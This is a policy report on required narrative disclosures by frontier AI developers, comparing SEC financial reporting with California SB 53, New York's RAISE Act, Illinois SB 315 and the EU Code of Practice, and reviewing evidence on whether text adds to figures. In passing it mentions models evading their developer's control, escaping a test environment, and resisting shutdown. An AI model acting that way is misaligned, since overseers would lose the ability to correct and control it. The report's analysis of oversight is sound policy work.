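# Required Narrative Disclosure by Frontier AI Developers: Training Runs, Evaluations and Incidents

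## What is a narrative disclosure, and what is it for?

A narrative disclosure is a prose account of what a company did, what happened and why, and what the company concluded. A numerical report gives figures in a fixed form, such as the computing power used, a test score or a count of accidents. Publicly traded companies have long had to write narrative disclosures about their finances. Several laws now require frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the largest scale, to write them about their models too.

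In a training run, a developer passes data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its output, often over weeks or months. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Lawmakers often use compute to decide which companies a rule covers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, called such thresholds imperfect but necessary.

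An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. An incident is an event in which a model, or someone's handling of it, caused harm or got past a safeguard. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. A safety framework is a developer's published, standing policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A system card is a developer's published report on one model's capabilities, tests and safeguards, usually released with the model.

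### A score and a paragraph

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 200 tasks, each of which is to break into a simulated computer network. The numerical report is one line, "Network intrusion: 31% of tasks completed." The narrative might read as follows.

> We first gave the model one hour for each task, and it completed 12%. We saw in the logs that it had often run out of time while still making progress, so we raised the limit to four hours, and the score rose to 31%. We did not try a longer limit. Our safety framework calls for extra safeguards at 40%. We thought a patient attacker could probably get the model to 40%, so we added the safeguards anyway and delayed the release by three weeks.

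A reader with only the score and the framework could do little more than compare 31 with 40. The paragraph adds that the score depends heavily on a time limit the developer chose, that the score may still have been rising when testing stopped, and that the developer took more precautions than its own rule required.

The two time limits and two scores would fit in a table, and a well-designed form would include fields for them. The developer's reason for raising the limit and its judgement about the patient attacker need prose. When somebody claims that a narrative is informative, it is worth checking which of its contents are figures that the numerical report left out.

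A developer could also have written: "We tested the model rigorously for cyber risk and concluded that it was safe to release with appropriate safeguards." That is also a narrative disclosure, but it is boilerplate, wording that would be equally true of many companies in many years, and nobody could act on it. The longer paragraph has a weakness too, because outsiders have to take the developer's word for the 12%, the logs and the reasoning.

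### The model from finance

A US public company's annual report includes financial statements, which the company prepares under common accounting rules and an independent auditor checks. Managers must also explain the figures in a section called management's discussion and analysis. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires this because figures with brief footnotes "may be insufficient for an investor to judge the quality of earnings" (*Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, 1989). Quality here means, roughly, how well this year's profit predicts next year's.

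In one of the examples in that release, a company's operating income rose 47 percent, from $15 million to $22 million. Its managers explained that substantially all of the increase came from one large contract, which they had completed for less than they expected. They added that new contracts would replace only part of that profit because the industry was slowing, and that income in the current year would be significantly lower. An investor who had projected the 47 percent increase forward would have wrongly expected income to keep rising.

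Managers must also discuss known trends and uncertainties, and the SEC set a two-step test for this. Managers first ask whether the trend or event is likely to happen. If they can determine that it is not reasonably likely, they need not disclose it. If they cannot determine that, they must assume it will happen, assess the consequences objectively, and disclose it unless they conclude that a material effect is not reasonably likely. In the SEC's example, the environmental regulator had named a company as liable for hazardous waste at three sites. The company did not yet know what the clean-up would cost or how much insurers would pay, but it had to discuss the matter because it could not rule out a material effect. The duty covers only what managers already know, and predicting new trends is optional.

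The SEC deliberately kept the requirement general because it believed a detailed list would encourage boilerplate. Companies did not reliably meet the requirement. In 1988, SEC staff reviewed the filings of 218 companies, focusing on management's discussion. They sent comments to 206 of the companies, and 72 amended their filings. The SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2003) still had to tell companies that the section should let investors see the business "through the eyes of management" and should not be "a recitation of financial statements in narrative form". The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021) rewrote the rule but kept the duty to discuss known trends.

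Auditors have a limited role in checking narrative disclosures. Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors, the auditor must read the text that accompanies the financial statements and consider whether any of it is materially inconsistent with them. Beyond that, according to the PCAOB's *AS 2710 ARM Amendment*, the auditor is responsible only for the financial information named in the audit report and has "no obligation to perform any procedures to corroborate other information". If managers write that sales rose when the audited accounts show that they fell, the auditor should notice and raise it with the company, but if managers write that sales fell because a competitor cut its prices, the auditor need not find out whether that was the cause.

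This limit was a choice. In 1986 the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand proposed that companies disclose more about business risks and that auditors carry out set procedures on those disclosures. The heads of seven accounting firms proposed something similar, but with full audit coverage. The SEC asked for comments, and nearly all of the 196 people and organizations that replied were opposed.

The PCAOB told auditors in *AI 20* ("AI" here stands for "auditing interpretation") that they need not read what a company puts on its website, even when the audited statements appear on the same site. Developers generally publish system cards on their websites, so an auditor would have no duty to read a system card there, even if the developer were a listed company and the card contradicted the accounts.

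Finance also developed rules for its figures before it required managers to explain them. Congress required standard financial reporting in the Securities Acts of 1933 and 1934, and accountants refined the rules over the following decades. The requirement for a management's discussion dates only from 1968, and its modern framework from 1980. By then, managers had figures to explain, and auditors could check the explanations against them. Frontier developers are writing their explanations before anyone has agreed on rules for the figures or audited them.

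### How the idea reached AI

Tim O'Reilly, founder of the technical publisher O'Reilly Media, applied the accounting comparison to AI early on. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023), he asked AI companies to agree on "a comprehensive set of operating metrics" and to report them regularly to regulators and the public. He wanted a standards body to write the rules, regulators to enforce them and auditors to check the reports. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping to run their own ventures, and regulators adopted it much later. O'Reilly argued that rules for AI should likewise start from the measurements that developers already make for themselves.

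That was mainly a call for numbers. Two years later, in *AI regulation*, O'Reilly (2025) explicitly asked for prose as well. He proposed that companies disclose their total spending on safety, "a narrative about how and where safety tools are being deployed", and figures from daily operation, such as how often people try to get round a model's safeguards and how often they succeed. He thought these disclosures together were more valuable than any disclosure of what models can do, because companies gain by spending little on safety. He did not compare actual disclosures to support this ranking.

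The common rules have been hard to establish. O'Reilly co-directs the AI Disclosures Project, a research group at the Social Science Research Council. In *One Year Later* (2025), the project conceded that it "didn't get very far initially" because it was hard to find a standard language for such a young technology. It had turned instead to the logs and dashboards that companies already use to monitor their systems.

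Another line of thought began with social media platforms, which since 2010 have published transparency reports with counts of government requests and removed posts. In 2024 Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports*, proposed an equivalent for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. They thought the best of the platforms' reports were useful because they gathered the information in one place, under predictable headings, with enough context to interpret it. Even the word "user" needs explaining, since platforms count users differently. They also found that platforms chose for themselves what to include, that their reports were not comparable, and that the reports often left out how the figures had been calculated. Their proposal specified 100 items of information and was meant to correct these faults while keeping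 what made the best reports useful. Six major government policies of the time left 57 of those items uncovered.

The same paper gives a good example of a figure that needs hardly any explanation. Under an EU law that prescribes what large platforms must count, X reported the primary languages of its content moderators. More than 2,000 had English as their primary language, while several other languages, including Dutch, Polish and Italian, had at most two moderators each. A Dutch regulator would have learned no more from a written explanation by the company than from the Dutch figure. If a law can require the right count, it should require that instead of a narrative.

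*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, October 2025) is the proposal closest to the finance model. It suggests that the SEC treat AI much as it has treated cybersecurity since 2023. A public company would report a material AI incident on Form 8-K, the notice that companies file within four business days of an important event. Its annual report would include a standing section on how it tests and monitors its AI systems, who is accountable for them, and which outside suppliers it depends on. A matter is "material", in the usual legal sense, if a reasonable investor would probably think it important, given its likelihood and size.

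They argued partly that companies, left to themselves, volunteer good news. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings from November 2022 to September 2025 and used a small language model to classify the tone of those with enough text. It labelled 4,952 positive and 1,367 negative. Such classification is imprecise, but the gap is too wide for errors to explain.

*AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2025) defines an incident more narrowly than a safety regulator would want. An incident must be reported if it has a meaningful effect on the business, for example if a model misprices loans or an outage interrupts service. A model that got out of its test environment and did no damage might never qualify. The restriction is deliberate, because the paper contrasts the story of a runaway superintelligence with that of a commercial technology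 under pressure for profit, and holds that only the commercial story belongs in corporate filings.

They also complained that the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were private companies and so outside the SEC's regular reporting rules. That began to change on October 26, 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the public. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, the 335-page filing lists risks including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and models that might resist being shut down.

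The finance model may soon change. *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting* (Atkins, 2026) describes Regulation S-K, the rulebook that requires a management's discussion, as the central repository for disclosure outside the financial statements. The law firm King & Spalding reports that the SEC chair also said in the statement that his staff were well advanced in exploring amendments to Regulation S-K.

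### Who reads these accounts, and to decide what

Information is useful to a reader if it could change what the reader does, and the readers of a developer's account have different decisions to make. In the invented case above, a regulator deciding whether to investigate would do nothing about a score of 31%, but might well write to the developer after reading its admission that nobody had tried a longer time limit. A customer, such as a bank deciding whether to buy a model to build into its software, will care less about simulated break-ins than about what went wrong for other customers and whether the developer has fixed it.

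An investor or insurer has to price the risk, which requires some idea of both the likelihood and the size of a loss. Sometimes no price would be enough to cover it. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large for it to insure against, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

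A legislator deciding whether to change the law needs accounts that can be compared across several companies and several years. O'Reilly complained in 2023 that disclosures were so haphazard that comparing them was almost impossible.

Finally, another developer has to decide whether its own systems have the same fault and how to fix it. It needs more technical detail than any other reader on the list, and that detail may also help an attacker or a commercial rival. No single public document is likely to suit all these readers. O'Reilly expected that companies would make some disclosures to the public and others only to auditors, but he did not say which.

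Whether the law should require such accounts depends on the answers to three questions. Does a narrative change any of these decisions once the reader has the figures? What would a rule have to require so that a developer writes the paragraph about the time limit and not the one-line assurance? Can anyone outside the company find out whether the paragraph is true?

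## What must frontier developers already report in words, and what in numbers?

Three US states and the European Union have passed laws requiring frontier developers to explain how they assess and limit severe risks. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the EU's rules have applied to new models since August 2025. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect on January 1, 2027. All of these laws require far more prose than figures. The state laws do not require a developer to disclose how much compute it used to train a model, although that amount determines whether the law covers the developer.

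### The states' common template

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as versions of one template, which California wrote. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later training that modifies the model. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

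The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes a model that misprices loans, which is the kind of failure that Strauss and O'Reilly want companies to report to investors.

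A large developer must publish a safety framework covering ten topics, including how it sets the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risk from models it uses internally. It must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

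When a developer releases a new frontier model, or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer, large or not, must give seven basic items:

- its website
- a way for people to contact it
- the release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output the model produces, such as text or images
- the intended uses
- any general restrictions on use

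A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in a system card.

A developer owes no transparency report on a powerful model that it uses internally but has not released, even if that use lasts a long time. To cover this gap, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The state keeps these summaries confidential, and they are exempt from its public records law.

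New York and Illinois copied most of this, often word for word. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced an earlier text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each topic, a phrase missing from California's version. If a developer wants its own schedule for the internal-use summaries, the regulator, a new office within the Department of Financial Services, must agree to it. A large developer must also file a statement with the office naming its main owners and contacts, and renew it every two years.

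Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but its text delays the duty to publish a framework until January 2028. Illinois added an annual independent audit and a requirement that the summaries in the transparency report be machine-readable.

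Apart from incident reports and audits, the four regimes require the following.

| Regime and status | Who is covered | Required prose | Required figures | Who receives it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53.** Binding since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; transparency report with summaries of risk assessments, results, outside evaluators' part and other steps taken; summaries of internal-use risk | None beyond the release date | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries | $1 million per violation |
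| **New York, RAISE Act.** Binding from January 1, 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same documents; framework must be "in detail" | None beyond the release date | Public; new office in the Department of Financial Services for internal-use summaries | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| **Illinois, SB 315.** Binding from January 1, 2027; framework from January 1, 2028 | Same thresholds | Same documents; transparency report summaries must be machine-readable | None beyond the release date | Public; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security for internal-use summaries | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
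| **EU, AI Act with Code of Practice.** Act binding; Code a voluntary way to comply | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, presumed to include any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Safety framework; Model Report on the model, its risks, tests and safeguards, and the reasons for releasing it | Act: training compute, training time, energy use, number of data points. Code: all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test | AI Office; public summary where necessary | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

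### How little a state report could contain

The state laws require a summary of the "results" of the risk assessments, which a developer may give as scores or in a sentence. The invented developer's model completed 12 percent of simulated break-ins when it had one hour for each and 31 percent when it had four. In California, the developer could write that it had assessed the model for cyber risk, that the model had stayed below the threshold in its framework, that an outside firm had run some of the tests, and that it had added safeguards as a precaution. That would touch on each of the four required summaries without giving any scores. The law sets no minimum, though the Attorney General might object that such a thin text is not a summary.

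SB 53 also sets no format, although the legislature's findings at the start of the bill call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and New York's findings use nearly the same words. The operative sections contain no standard form, list of tests, unit of measurement or common threshold. Each large developer defines its own thresholds, decides how to assess its models against them, and summarizes what it found. Two developers could therefore both report that a model fell short of the threshold for dangerous cyber capability and mean different things. Readers can compare the seven basic items, such as the list of languages, but will learn little from them about catastrophic risk.

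Illinois came closest to prescribing a format by calling for machine-readable summaries, intended "to facilitate verification of model claims". The Act's definitions do not include "machine-readable", and on an ordinary reading a plain text file would qualify. Software could then collect every developer's summaries, but it could not make them comparable if one developer reported scores and another described its results only in words.

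New York could require more reporting without passing another law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) points out that the new office can make rules, and that the Act expressly lets it consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. A standard table of test conditions and results would fit within that power. The Act's own examples cover other kinds of disclosure, such as information after an incident, so the office would have to propose the table on its own initiative.

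### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act applies to "general-purpose AI models", which are roughly what the state laws call foundation models. Its strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning risk specific to the most advanced models and large enough to affect the whole EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations to capture these models, which is a tenth of the American threshold. The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules assumed that the rules would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years and urged the Commission to update it. A developer must notify the Commission when it is developing such a model, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

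The Act is binding but general, and the detail is in a Code of Practice that developers may sign. Developers that don't sign must show by other adequate means that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a signatory writes a safety framework and then, for each model, a Safety and Security Model Report. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In it, the developer must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and how large a safety margin it allowed. It must list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how it decided to go ahead and whether anyone outside the company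 influenced that decision. It must also describe the limits of its safeguards and, in general terms, how it intends to develop the model over the next six months.

For evaluations, the developer must provide all results relevant to understanding the risks. It must explain how it ran and scored each test and how it drew out the model's full abilities. It must also compare the scores across model versions and test settings and, where applicable, with human scores. It must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and many more if the AI Office requests them. The samples let the regulator see some of what happened in a test and judge the score for itself.

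The invented developer would have to write a much fuller report for Brussels than for Sacramento. The 12 percent and the 31 percent are results of the same test in different settings, so it would have to give both and explain the change in the time limit. Its belief that a patient attacker could reach 40 percent bears on the safety margin. It would also have to consider whether its justification would still hold if attackers could run the model for longer than four hours. The developer would choose the wording, but answering the chapter's questions would produce most of the content of the longer paragraph in that example.

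The report is due by the time the developer puts the model on the market. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, the developer may take up to 15 more business days if it first submits an interim version with its reasons for proceeding. It must update the report when something materially undermines those reasons. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies. Each update includes a log of what changed and why.

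The chapter still leaves much of the measurement to the developer. Each signatory defines its own risk tiers, but these must be measurable, be defined by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The signatory may estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm entirely in words. The chapter accepts scores such as "moderate" and "critical", and two companies may mean different things by the same score.

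One unusual item in the framework is a forecast. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached, and it must give its assumptions. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Most of what developers write about risk is hard to test later, but the AI Office can compare this forecast with the date on which the developer reports exceeding that tier. The comparison is imperfect because the same company makes the forecast and decides when a model has exceeded the tier.

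The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deliberately favored prose over key performance indicators, the standard measures an organization uses to track its performance. The drafters left the indicators out, said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead, and told readers not to expect indicators in the final version.

The Act itself requires developers to have some figures ready for the European Commission's AI Office: the compute and time used for training, the known or estimated energy consumption, and the number of data points in the training data. Signatories keep this documentation up to date and provide it to the AI Office on request. They also give relevant information to companies that want to build the model into their own products.

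The public sees much less of this than the AI Office, which receives the Model Report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. A signatory must publish summaries of its framework and Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. A customer or investor would therefore learn little directly from the Model Report, the most demanding of these documents. In California, the public and the regulator read the same framework and transparency report. A developer that operates in both the EU and California could satisfy California with a short public summary while the AI Office holds the test scores behind it.

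### Prose before figures

In finance, managers had to explain their figures only after those figures followed common rules and were audited. The state AI laws require developers to explain their results before such rules and audits are in place. A Californian who reads that a model stayed below its developer's threshold may not have the model's score or know how close it came.

The contrast with finance is weaker in the EU, since the Act prescribes figures and the Code adds test results. But only the figures for compute, training time, energy and data have a common definition, or something close to one, and these describe what went into the model. The prose in a Model Report is mainly about what the model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, and developers choose the tests for both. A regulator could use the compute figure to check a claim that a new model is only slightly larger than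 the last one, but not a claim that it is only slightly more dangerous.

This order is defensible because a legislature that fixed a list of tests in 2025 would have risked making developers report scores that soon stopped separating dangerous models from safe ones. A duty to summarize whatever assessments the developer makes does not go out of date in the same way, but it lets the developer decide what there is to summarize. A law could, however, require developers to state compute, training time and test settings regardless of which tests were in use that year.

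### The ban on false and misleading statements

All three state laws provide for penalties if what a developer writes is untrue, and they contain the same two prohibitions. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its safety framework.

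On its face, the ban covers statements about those subjects in blog posts, interviews and sales presentations, as well as in the documents that the laws require. This is broader than a financial auditor's task, which does not extend to what a company puts on its website. The ban does not cover claims about a model's energy use or its accuracy in ordinary office work.

An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose the invented developer published its 31 percent believing it was correct, then found that the figure was wrong because a fault in its test software had stopped the model early on half of the tasks. If its engineers had made the usual checks and the fault was hard to spot, the exception would probably protect the company. If an engineer had reported the fault before publication and nobody had followed it up, the company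 would struggle to show that the statement was reasonable, even if its executives sincerely believed it.

The word "misleading" matters because a developer can deceive readers with a true figure. If it published the 12 percent alone, readers would underestimate the model by more than half, and the Attorney General could argue that the omission made the statement misleading. The Attorney General would find it much harder to bring a case against "we tested the model rigorously and applied appropriate safeguards", because "rigorously" and "appropriate" have no agreed meaning, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company to write the vaguer sentence.

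Developers also have a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague. A large developer can be fined for failing to comply with its own framework, and the Attorney General can enforce a promise of extra safeguards at a 40 percent threshold more easily than a promise of "proportionate" safeguards. A rule against false statements works best alongside a rule that makes developers be specific, but the state laws require little specificity.

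Redaction could also weaken enforcement. A developer may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if the Attorney General investigates within that time.

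The fines are small for companies of this size. California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, although fines for several violations could add up. The EU's ceiling is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In each of the three states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, and they apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that misled the public about catastrophic risk would break the law but not face these penalties.

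### Where things stood in late 2026

The states' compute threshold of 10²⁶ comes from a federal order that has since been revoked. The law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it mirrors the figure in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order required developers of models trained with that much compute to report to the federal government, and officials planned to collect the reports at regular intervals. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the plan.

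In late 2026, developers were therefore legally required to write these accounts in California and the EU, and had a few weeks or months to prepare before the duties took effect in New York and Illinois. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Commission could not demand information, require access to a model or order a recall until August 2, 2026, a year after the EU duties began. During that year, the office that received Model Reports could not use these powers to follow up on them.

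The United States had no comparable binding requirement at the federal level. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, but developers owe no reports under it unless Congress passes it.

A federal law could change what the states receive. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. California, New York and Illinois also let a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own if the state has designated the federal rule as equivalent. In California and New York, the federal rule can replace only incident reporting, so developers would still have to produce the framework and the transparency report. Illinois's wording allows it to replace the requirements of the whole Act, if the federal rule also requires independent audits.

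## Does narrative text add information once the numbers are known?

Frontier developers have written legally required accounts for little more than a year, which is too short to learn whether the accounts improve anyone's decisions. Company reports have a much longer record, and researchers have compared tens of thousands of them with what later happened to the companies to test whether adding the text to the figures improves forecasts. Most studies find that it does, particularly when the text changes how a reader should interpret the figures. However, one recent study of large companies found almost no benefit, and there is good evidence that required text gets longer and vaguer over the years.

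### What a narrative is worth to someone with a decision to make

The incremental value of a narrative is how much better a decision is expected to turn out when it is made with figures and text instead of figures alone. *Estimating the Private Value of Financial Statement Statistics* applies the same idea to figures, and measures what each one is worth to an investor who already knows others. For an investor who knows a company's current return on equity (its profit as a share of the owners' capital), knowing next year's return in advance is worth six times more than knowing next year's sales growth, and knowing next year's debt level is worth practically nothing.

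In an invented example, a regulator reads a developer's figures and puts the chance of a serious failure at 10 percent. A failure that the regulator misses costs $8 million, and a $1 million investigation always averts that loss. Without an investigation, the expected loss is 10 percent of $8 million, or $800,000. This is less than the cost of investigating, so the regulator does nothing.

Now suppose the developer must also explain in prose what went wrong in its tests. Developers with a serious problem admit to an unresolved cause 70 percent of the time. The rate is 20 percent among the rest, because engineers often leave harmless questions open too. Out of 100 developers, 10 have a serious problem, and 7 of those admit to an unresolved cause. So do 18 of the other 90. The regulator therefore sees 25 admissions, of which 7, or 28 percent, involve a serious problem. The average loss from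 ignoring an admission is 2.24, so the regulator investigates all 25. Only 3 of the 75 developers that admit nothing have a serious problem. The average loss from ignoring one of these developers is 0.32, so the regulator leaves them alone. It spends 25 on investigations and loses 24 on the three problems it misses, for a total of 49, or 0.49 per developer. The narrative is therefore worth 0.80 minus 0.49, or 0.31. It would be worth 0.70 if every developer with a serious problem made an admission and no others did.

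The value falls quickly if developers with serious problems become less candid.

| Serious cases in which the narrative admits an unresolved cause | Chance of a serious failure, given an admission | Expected loss | Value of the narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 28% | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 14% | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 0 |

If only 20 percent of developers with serious problems make admissions, they do so as often as developers without them, and the regulator learns nothing from an admission. The value reaches zero at about 26 percent, because below that point an admission doesn't raise the regulator's suspicion enough to justify an investigation. Silence wouldn't justify one either. Even if no developer with a serious problem admitted anything, a silent developer's chance of a serious failure would rise only to 12 percent, and the expected loss from ignoring it would be 0.98,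 just less than the loss from investigating.

Too many admissions can also make the narrative worthless. Suppose 70 percent of developers with serious problems still admit that some causes remain unresolved, but lawyers advise all other developers to write the same thing as a precaution, which may be true in every case. Once more than about 54 percent of those other developers do this, the regulator can no longer justify following up the admissions and is no better off than it was without the narrative.

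The figures also matter because they determine the regulator's initial estimate of the chance of a serious failure. With the original 70 and 20 percent, the narrative has value only if that estimate is between about 4 and 28 percent. Below that range the regulator would not investigate even after an admission, and above it the regulator would investigate even without one. Narratives are therefore most useful when the figures leave the regulator close to undecided about whether to investigate.

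The example generously assumes that the regulator knows how often each kind of developer makes admissions and that it weighs the text correctly. In practice, the regulator would have to learn those rates from past cases. A regulator that weighs the text correctly loses, at worst, only the time spent reading a useless narrative, but real readers can do worse if a confident tone reassures them.

### Text that changes the meaning of a figure

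A truthful explanation could make up for any of the three weaknesses of accounting figures that Ravula (2021) lists in *Text Analysis in Financial Disclosures*: managers can temporarily improve the figures around the reporting date, the figures describe the past, and they leave out many of the things that determine how a company will do.

*Context-Based Interpretation of Financial Information* (Kim and Nikolaev, 2024) is the most direct test of how explanations and figures work together. It used thousands of management's discussions from 1995 to 2020, according to Chicago Booth's *Large Language Models Can Improve Stock Market Forecasts*. Kim and Nikolaev ran the sentences about earnings from each discussion through BERT, a language model that represents a sentence as a list of numbers reflecting what its words mean in context. They combined these numbers with current and earlier figures,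 such as earnings and cash flows, and trained neural networks to predict whether earnings, cash flows and the share price would rise or fall.

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Does Context Matter in Interpreting Financial Information?*, Kim and Nikolaev describe giving the same text and figures to two versions of a forecasting network. In one version, the text and the figures could affect the forecast only separately. In the other, the text could change how much weight the network gave to a figure. The second version did better, with accuracy 3.64 percentage points higher for short-term share returns. That is a substantial gain, because random guessing would be right about half the time and, they add, even the best models of returns are rarely right more than 60 percent of the time.

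Both networks had the text, so the 3.64 points measure only the benefit of using it to interpret the figures, not the full benefit of having it. Kim and Nikolaev found that this interaction between text and figures was worth more than the text's direct contribution, and that the text helped most when the figures were less reliable.

One of their examples is GameStop, a chain of video game shops whose profitability fell sharply in 2011. Customers were delaying purchases because they expected a new generation of consoles, so the fall was likely to be temporary. A model given only the drop in profitability would have forecast poor returns for shareholders. The invented developer's explanation of its time limit similarly changes what its 12 percent means.

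Managers seem to use the text to fill gaps in the financial statements. *Financial Statement Adequacy and Firms' MD&A Disclosures* (Brown, Hinson and Tucker, 2024) found that when companies' financial statements were less adequate, their management's discussion and analysis (MD&A) contained more forward-looking statements and more discussion of measures outside the accounting rules. This doesn't establish that managers fill the gaps honestly, since a manager with weak official figures also has a motive to draw attention to more flattering ones.

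### A study that found almost nothing

In July 2026, Yin and Madelaine published a test with less encouraging results in *Signal or noise?*. They used 5,155 annual reports filed between 2013 and 2023 by large US companies in the S&P 500 to predict whether a company's earnings per share would rise or fall the following year, after allowing for its recent trend. They trained three kinds of statistical model on reports from 2013 to 2021 and tested them on 943 later ones. They ran each model with 21 financial variables alone, then with those variables plus a summary of what the report was about.

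| Model | Accuracy with figures alone | Accuracy with figures and text |
|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 62.3% | 59.2% |
| Random Forest | 66.7% | 66.4% |
| XGBoost | 69.5% | 67.2% |

With the text added, all three models made more mistakes out of 943 forecasts: roughly 29 more for Lasso, 3 more for Random Forest and 22 more for XGBoost. Two of the models improved very slightly on another measure of accuracy, which balances false alarms against missed increases. Yin and Madelaine repeated the test without the pandemic years, and the models still did better with the figures alone. When they used a shorter summary of the text, Random Forest improved but the other two models did not. They concluded that the text had limited and inconsistent value.

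An ideal reader could not have done worse with the text, because such a reader would ignore anything useless. A statistical model has to learn what to ignore from past examples. The text added 140 variables to the original 21, and the models had only 4,212 examples to learn which variables mattered. Some of the patterns they learned were probably coincidences that did not recur. The result is therefore evidence about this way of using the text, and weaker evidence that the text contained nothing useful.

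Some parts of the text were more useful than others. Of the 40 text variables the best model relied on most, more than 25 matched the vocabulary of management's discussion and 7 matched that of the section on risks. Yin and Madelaine suggest that analysts read selected sections rather than whole filings.

### Earnings calls and press releases

On an earnings call, managers present the quarter's figures and then take questions from analysts. *Narratives Contextualizing Numeric Disclosures* covers 34,918 of these calls by 1,621 US companies between 2007 and 2020. It measures features such as the tone of the language, how specific it was and how much of it was new, separately for the managers' introductions, the analysts' questions and the managers' answers. Adding these features to the financial figures substantially improved a model's ability to explain both immediate and longer-term share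 price responses.

Tone accounted for much of the immediate response, while the longer-term response depended more on content such as the company's strategy. The text mattered most when earnings were far below expectations or very close to them. The latter case fits the regulator's example, since a result close to expectations gives an investor little reason to buy or sell, so the explanation has more influence on the decision.

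Analysts on an earnings call can press managers about points they left out, but readers of an annual report get only what the company chose to explain. Required written disclosures from frontier developers might therefore be less informative than evidence from earnings calls suggests, unless a regulator can send back questions and expects answers.

*Corporate Earnings Calls and Analyst Beliefs* (2025) tests whether text adds information by comparing predictions made from figures alone, transcripts alone and both together. The text markedly improved predictions of what analysts expected a company to earn and how much they disagreed. But this result shows only that the text influences analysts or that both reflect the same news, and the analysts could all be wrong.

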